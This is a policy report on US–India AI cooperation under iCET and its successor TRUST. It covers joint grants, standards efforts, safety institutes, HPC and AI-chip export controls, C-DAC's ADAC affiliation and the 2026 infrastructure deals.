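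IUSSTF reports that the team has developed battery-powered treatment equipment and achieved "excellent clinical outcomes" in early lesions. It doesn't say how many patients were treated or how accurately the software sorts the lesions, and the results it describes are mostly about the light treatment, not the AI. IUSSTF also credits the programme with a new department of photomedicine (treatment with light) at a Max hospital in Vaishali, near Delhi. The department's existence is easy to verify, but a $120,000 grant can hardly have been the only reason for it.

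Neither account includes a sale, a patent or a new company that came out of the grant. It may be too early to expect one, because the fund awarded the grants in October 2024 for up to two years, and projects that used the full period would not have finished before late 2026. The lung project's main product, its software, already existed, so it cannot count as an iCET invention. The grant paid for making it useful in a rural district, which is what the fund had asked for.

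### Later competitions

At the October 2024 award ceremony, the two governments announced the fund's next competition, which offered just over $1 million for work on advanced materials and critical minerals. Critical minerals are raw materials that industry needs and may struggle to obtain if a major supplier cuts exports. Applicants had to develop materials for at least one of six fields, including semiconductors, quantum computing and "AI systems (GPSs)", so AI was now a possible use of the research rather than its subject. "GPSs" is probably a mistake for GPUs, the processors that run most AI models.

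The competition opened on 27 January 2025 and closed on 25 April, after an extension. IUSSTF describes it as aligned with TRUST, which did not exist when the competition opened. The fund had planned it under iCET and later relabelled it. A joint panel heard the shortlisted teams in November 2025. On 18 December a committee completed the financial checks and sent all the remaining proposals to the board, which had yet to decide.

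The next competition no longer included AI among its themes. The DST published the notice, *Building U.S.-India Partnerships to Drive Innovation in Critical Minerals and Quantum Technology* (2026), on 30 June 2026, with a deadline of 31 July. Its two themes are quantum technology, and critical minerals and their supply chains. The maximum grant rose to 15 million rupees, or about $165,000.

The notice does not exclude AI. A team that used machine learning to search for mineral deposits could presumably apply, much as the underground-mapping project did in the quantum category in 2023. But a company with an AI tool for detecting cancer or tuberculosis no longer has an obvious place in the competition.

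## Trustworthy AI, standards and access to computing

The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023), the fact sheet on the first iCET meeting, promised common AI standards and benchmarks. No agency was responsible for that promise, whereas agencies with their own funding ran the research grants and the AI competition. There is no sign that the two governments ever produced any common standards or benchmarks.

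### How a joint standard could have come about

The obvious forum was ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. Each participating country has one vote. The Bureau of Indian Standards, a government body, votes for India. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, votes for the United States and runs the committee's secretariat.

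A standard typically takes about three years:

1. A member proposes it. Two-thirds of the countries voting must agree, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. The experts write a draft.
3. Committee members comment, and the experts revise the draft until they reach consensus. This means that no important group still firmly opposes it on a point of substance, not that everyone agrees with every line.
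4. The national bodies vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. The two organisations publish the standard.

The United States and India could have proposed a standard together, sent experts to the same working group or coordinated their votes, but the two could not have passed one on their own. It is also hard to credit iCET with anything the committee published. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI, came out in December 2023, but members had begun work on it before iCET existed.

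A simpler option was to work through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the same month as the first iCET meeting, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The agency could have worked with MeitY or the Bureau of Indian Standards on a "crosswalk", a table that matches the requirements of one country's guidance to the other's. NIST published one with Singapore in October 2023.

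US cooperation with the European Union offers a closer comparison. The US–EU Trade and Technology Council's *Joint Roadmap* (2022) compared the two sides' approaches to AI risk and set out common work on terminology and standards. Six months later the council published a modest list of agreed definitions for 65 AI terms.

The United States and India have no known equivalent. Common standards were still only a proposal in February 2024, when a Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) listed them among five areas for cooperation. It suggested that the two countries first build scientific agreement on the risks of AI, which would help them set standards. *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank ORF America, proposes an AI Standards Council with staff from NIST, MeitY and other agencies. The iCET promise had probably not produced a working channel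 by then, since there would otherwise be little reason to propose a council.

### What the two sides discussed

Official working groups on AI exchanged notes on practical cooperation and on new initiatives such as the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, according to Chaudhuri and Bhandari. The two researchers recommended that India's National Security Council Secretariat, MeitY and the Ministry of External Affairs coordinate their work on AI, "if this is not happening already". Even people close to iCET apparently did not know whether anyone was coordinating this work on the Indian side.

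Carnegie India and the Ministry of External Affairs hosted the first large Track 1.5 meeting in December 2022, where the discussion of AI focused on computing. Carnegie India organised another in December 2023, alongside the interim iCET review. American participants explained President Biden's new executive order on AI and the voluntary safety commitments that US companies had signed. The Indian side described its early thinking on AI policy and its plans to build computing capacity. The discussions did not commit either government to any action.

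India also hosted the annual summit of the Global Partnership on AI that month. Members had elected India as chair in 2022, before Biden promised to support it in that role, so the promise required little of the United States. India used the position to argue for wider access to computing, and American participants told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that they valued India as a voice for developing countries.

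The two countries came closest to a shared definition of trustworthy AI at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and India supported it. The resolution describes such systems as reliable, explainable, ethical and respectful of privacy and human rights, among other qualities. This description is more detailed than anything in the iCET documents, but the resolution is not binding and excludes military AI. It can hardly be credited to iCET, since more than 120 countries sponsored it.

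The governments also did not report a joint programme on AI education or bias. The White House fact sheet of January 2025 praises easier visa rules for Indian AI scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, including changes to the H-1B visa for skilled workers. These changes applied to other nationalities too. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, which probably outweighed the earlier changes for most employers.

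India was meanwhile funding its own work on responsible AI. A government reply to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), lists projects on explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms, and presents them as Indian, with no American role.

### Two safety institutes that barely overlapped

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI systems and studies their risks. The United States set one up within NIST after Biden's executive order of October 2023. India did not yet have one in May 2024, when it signed a ministerial statement in Seoul encouraging such institutes to cooperate.

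Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). That was more than three weeks after the last iCET meeting and ten days into Trump's second term. Under the "hub and spoke" model described in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and take on its projects.

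The closest known contact with the American institute came before the announcement. Its representatives and counterparts from Britain and Singapore attended a Carnegie India workshop in Bengaluru in October 2024 on how India might assess AI risks. India was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco the following month. There is no public sign of an agreement between the Indian and American institutes since then.

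The US and Indian AI safety institutes had little time to form a partnership. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, evaluate rival countries' AI, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI still tests models and works on standards, so the change did not rule out cooperation. But its job now included opposing foreign rules, which made it a less natural partner for an Indian institute that was helping to shape them.

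The Indian institute was still active in March 2026, when the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as developing tools and frameworks with universities, start-ups and industry. India's AI governance guidelines, as summarised by the government's press office, PIB, give it a role alongside a new AI Governance Group and an expert committee.

### The Carnegie India assessment

In October 2024, Chaudhuri and Bhandari published the most detailed assessment of iCET. They checked the promises in the June 2023 joint statement against later fact sheets, and added interviews and their own notes from two years of meetings. They separated outcomes that readers could verify from "momentum", which they admitted nobody could measure or disprove.

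They concluded that iCET was delivering. Their evidence included a $2.75 billion chip assembly and testing plant that the American company Micron was building in Gujarat, although they accepted that the investment was not a direct result of iCET. They also reported that some Indian entrepreneurs had obtained US export licences in three to four months instead of a year or more.

They were much less positive about AI: "We have not seen much happen apart from Track 1.5 meetings". They described such meetings as crucial, but this praise is less persuasive because they had organised the December 2023 meeting themselves. Their wider finding that little else had happened is more credible, since two supporters of iCET had no obvious reason to play down its results.

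However, the finding is slightly too harsh. The paper's discussion of AI leaves out the NSF grants and the Endowment Fund's winners, whom the two governments had honoured 13 days before the paper appeared. The paper also says that the first iCET fact sheet did not mention export controls, but the White House version includes the promise to lower barriers to HPC exports. The paper is a better guide to AI policy and computing than to research funding.

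Others have not disputed the finding but have mostly been hopeful about the future. The *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) produced with ORF America, draws on two more Track 1.5 dialogues, in Washington and New Delhi, with more than 150 participants. Both organisations promote closer US–India cooperation. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, is more cautious and calls the technology partnership "long, uneven, yet steadily deepening".

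### Supercomputer exports and AI chips

The United States' promise to work with Congress on high-performance computing exports was more specific than its promise on standards. Congress was involved, probably because a 1997 law requires the president to report to it before relaxing supercomputer controls for a group of countries that includes India.

In June 2024 the Biden administration was still working on changing the high-performance computing (HPC) rules for India, according to a White House fact sheet. No change appears to have followed. The closing fact sheet of January 2025 lists a new export policy for missile and space technology and a plan to remove Indian nuclear organisations from a US restricted list, but does not mention HPC. Officials had promised the change three times, so they are unlikely to have left it out if they had achieved it.

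Other work on exports may still have helped Indian buyers. The two governments opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue in June 2023, and American officials ran workshops for Indian companies on how to apply for licences. But faster licensing would not lower the legal barriers, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari do not identify an AI or HPC purchase that this work helped.

By 2024, the US government was considering export controls on advanced AI models for China and Russia, and Indian officials and companies had begun to worry that India could face similar restrictions. Chaudhuri and Bhandari repeatedly heard the question "Could this happen to us?" On 13 January 2025, a week after the last iCET meeting, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, a broader set of export controls that affected India and covered advanced AI chips as well as the most powerful AI models.

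The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely cut off. India was in the middle group, where each country could generally import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and approved data-centre operators had separate allowances. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington.

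This probably explains why, a week earlier, the two governments had promised a framework on AI investment and technology protections. The framework could have become the security agreement India needed for a higher limit. India still ended up in the same group as most of the world, despite two years in a special technology partnership with the United States.

The limit was sizeable compared with India's public programme. Later that month Vaishnaw announced that suppliers would make more than 18,000 AI processors available through the programme. The limit would have constrained large commercial data centres much sooner. It never did, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

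### What joining ADAC gave India

The promise to help C-DAC, the Indian computing centre, join the Accelerated Data Analytics and Computing Institute (ADAC) led to a result. The iCET documents call ADAC a "US institute", which is only partly accurate, since it is a network of supercomputing centres founded by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science Tokyo.

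"Membership", the word in the June 2024 fact sheet, is also generous. ADAC's *Partners* lists C-DAC as an affiliate. ADAC's *Governance* sets out the difference:

| | Regular member | Affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical activities | Yes | Yes |
| Signs the founding memorandum | Yes | No |
| Seat on the governing board | One | None |
| How to join | Invitation, 75% vote and approval of a revised memorandum | One-page application, majority vote and approval by certain sponsoring agencies |

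Affiliates can join working groups on subjects such as AI, quantum computing and adapting software to new machines, and can attend workshops closed to outsiders. The benefit is technical advice from people who run some of the world's largest supercomputers. ADAC's rules do not give affiliates computing time, hardware or an exemption from export controls.

C-DAC has used this access at least once. ADAC's *Working Groups* records that C-DAC's Deepika H. V. gave a seminar on software for supercomputer users in January 2024, five months before the governments welcomed the centre's membership. It also lists a seminar hosted by C-DAC that August, but gives no speaker or title. ADAC's programme for its January and February 2026 meetings lists no C-DAC speakers, though C-DAC staff may have attended.

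It is unclear how much the US government helped C-DAC join ADAC. Chaudhuri and Bhandari had "no visibility" on any US support for C-DAC. Several ADAC centres are US government laboratories, so American officials may well have had to approve the application. Either way, C-DAC has joined ADAC since Biden made the promise.

The related promise to encourage HPC facilities in India is harder to trace. Chaudhuri and Bhandari mention an AI cluster that was moving to India as a "hub for innovation", but do not name its owner or location.

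### TRUST and the turn to infrastructure

Trump and Modi put computing at the centre of their AI agenda when they launched TRUST in February 2025. They promised to produce a roadmap by the end of the year for building AI infrastructure in India. It would identify obstacles to financing, powering and connecting large data centres that use American technology, and set milestones for removing them. *100 Days of Trust and Trump*, by Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, has a chapter on the planned roadmap.

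Neither government appears to have published the roadmap by the deadline. In early 2026 the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group, still spoke of "advancing a joint roadmap" at the upcoming New Delhi AI summit, according to Asianet Newsable's *USISPF to Partner with India for AI Impact Summit 2026*. The group may have meant a different document, but its wording does not suggest that a finished roadmap existed.

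The delay came in 2025, which Raja Mohan describes as a year of tariff disputes and "deep dissonance" between the two countries. India was not among the first members of Pax Silica, a coalition the United States launched that December to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and infrastructure needed for AI.

India joined Pax Silica two months later, on the fifth day of the AI Impact Summit, according to Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The two countries also signed an AI Opportunity Partnership. Raja Mohan calls the two agreements a turning point and expects closer ties in chip supply chains and access to AI computing.

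Companies announced more concrete plans at the summit. OpenAI began a programme for India with the Tata Group, and Nvidia was working with local providers to expand computing capacity, as reported in Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026). The summit series began in 2023 with a focus on AI safety, but companies and governments used this one to make deals.

At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, committed $50 million to PaxPass. The platform will verify cargo and use AI to assess risks in trade between trusted countries. ANI's *US-India AI Partnership* (2026) also reports a workforce programme with Stanford University, the Foundry School. Both are American initiatives for the coalition, and the $50 million is not a grant to India. MeitY's top official, S. Krishnan, met Helberg to discuss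 chip manufacturing and critical minerals.

That month, officials from both countries said they were moving from policy frameworks to concrete projects, according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026). In September, India New England News' *US Calls India an 'Extraordinary Opportunity' for AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that Washington was working with New Delhi on deeper AI cooperation. Free Press Journal's *US, India Join Forces To Strengthen Global Undersea Cable Security* described a project on undersea cable security that still used the TRUST name.

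Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, finds that India is building AI computing capacity faster than it can use it. A 20-year tax holiday has attracted data centres, but much of the capacity available to Indian users is idle despite subsidised prices. By then a shortage of computing was no longer India's clearest problem, and more chips alone would not put the idle capacity to use.

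iCET used "trustworthy" to describe how an AI system should behave, whereas the newer agreements mostly use "trusted" to describe suppliers and countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) is typical of the newer usage. Buying chips from a trusted supplier does not make an AI system trustworthy in the earlier sense, because those chips can still run a biased or unreliable model.

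On 11 February 2025, at a Paris summit that Modi co-chaired, India signed a declaration in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the United States refused to sign. Two days later, Modi and Trump launched TRUST, which replaced iCET.

Washington is still working on AI standards. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) promotes a NIST and CAISI project on secure standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The announcement presents the project as part of an American export strategy and does not give India a role in writing the standards.
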